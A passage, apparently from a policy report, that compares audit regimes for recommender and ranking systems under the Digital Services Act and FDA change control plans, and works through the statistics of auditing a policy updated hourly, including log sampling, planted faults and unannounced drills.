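| Digital Services Act, strictest rules | Recommenders on designated platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users | An independent auditor and the Commission | In force, with an audit at least once a year |
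| FDA change control plans | Rankers that are medical devices | The FDA, before the maker uses the plan | Optional, and available now |

### What a yearly audit can establish

A policy that changes every hour goes through 8,760 versions a year. If 1% of them, about 88, are harmful, an auditor who tests ten versions at random has less than a 10% chance of choosing even one harmful version. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to test about 300 versions, which would take 900,000 reviews at 3,000 per version.

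Harmful versions are also likely to come one after another, because each builds on the last. If 88 hourly versions in a row were harmful, they would span less than four days, and an auditor who inspected the live system for one randomly chosen week of the year would have only about a 3% chance of seeing any of them. The audit report may also be out of date by the time it is published, because the Digital Services Act gives a platform up to three months after receiving the report to publish it, and a policy updated hourly would change about 2,200 more times in three months.

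The log allows a much better audit. A random sample of 3,000 choices from the whole year can support a claim about the yearly average. But if 5% of choices were violations during those 88 hours and none were at other times, the yearly rate would be only 0.05%, and the system would still meet a yearly limit of 0.1%.

Sampling 3,000 choices from each month would take 36,000 reviews, 4% of the number needed to test 300 versions separately. The violation rate in the bad month would be about 0.6%, so reviewers could expect to find about 18 violations in that month's sample, and the auditor would almost certainly detect the episode.

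Software can check some claims for all 8,760 versions, such as whether every qualified applicant had at least a 2% chance of a first-page place. The auditor can also plant faults at the release gate and run unannounced drills. A yearly audit is therefore useful for judging the limits and procedures around the agent, though it can't certify each policy. However, a new reward introduced the day after the audit could invalidate much of the evidence, and the next audit might be a year away. The auditor should therefore list in the report the changes that would void its conclusions, and the operator should arrange a new check after any of them.
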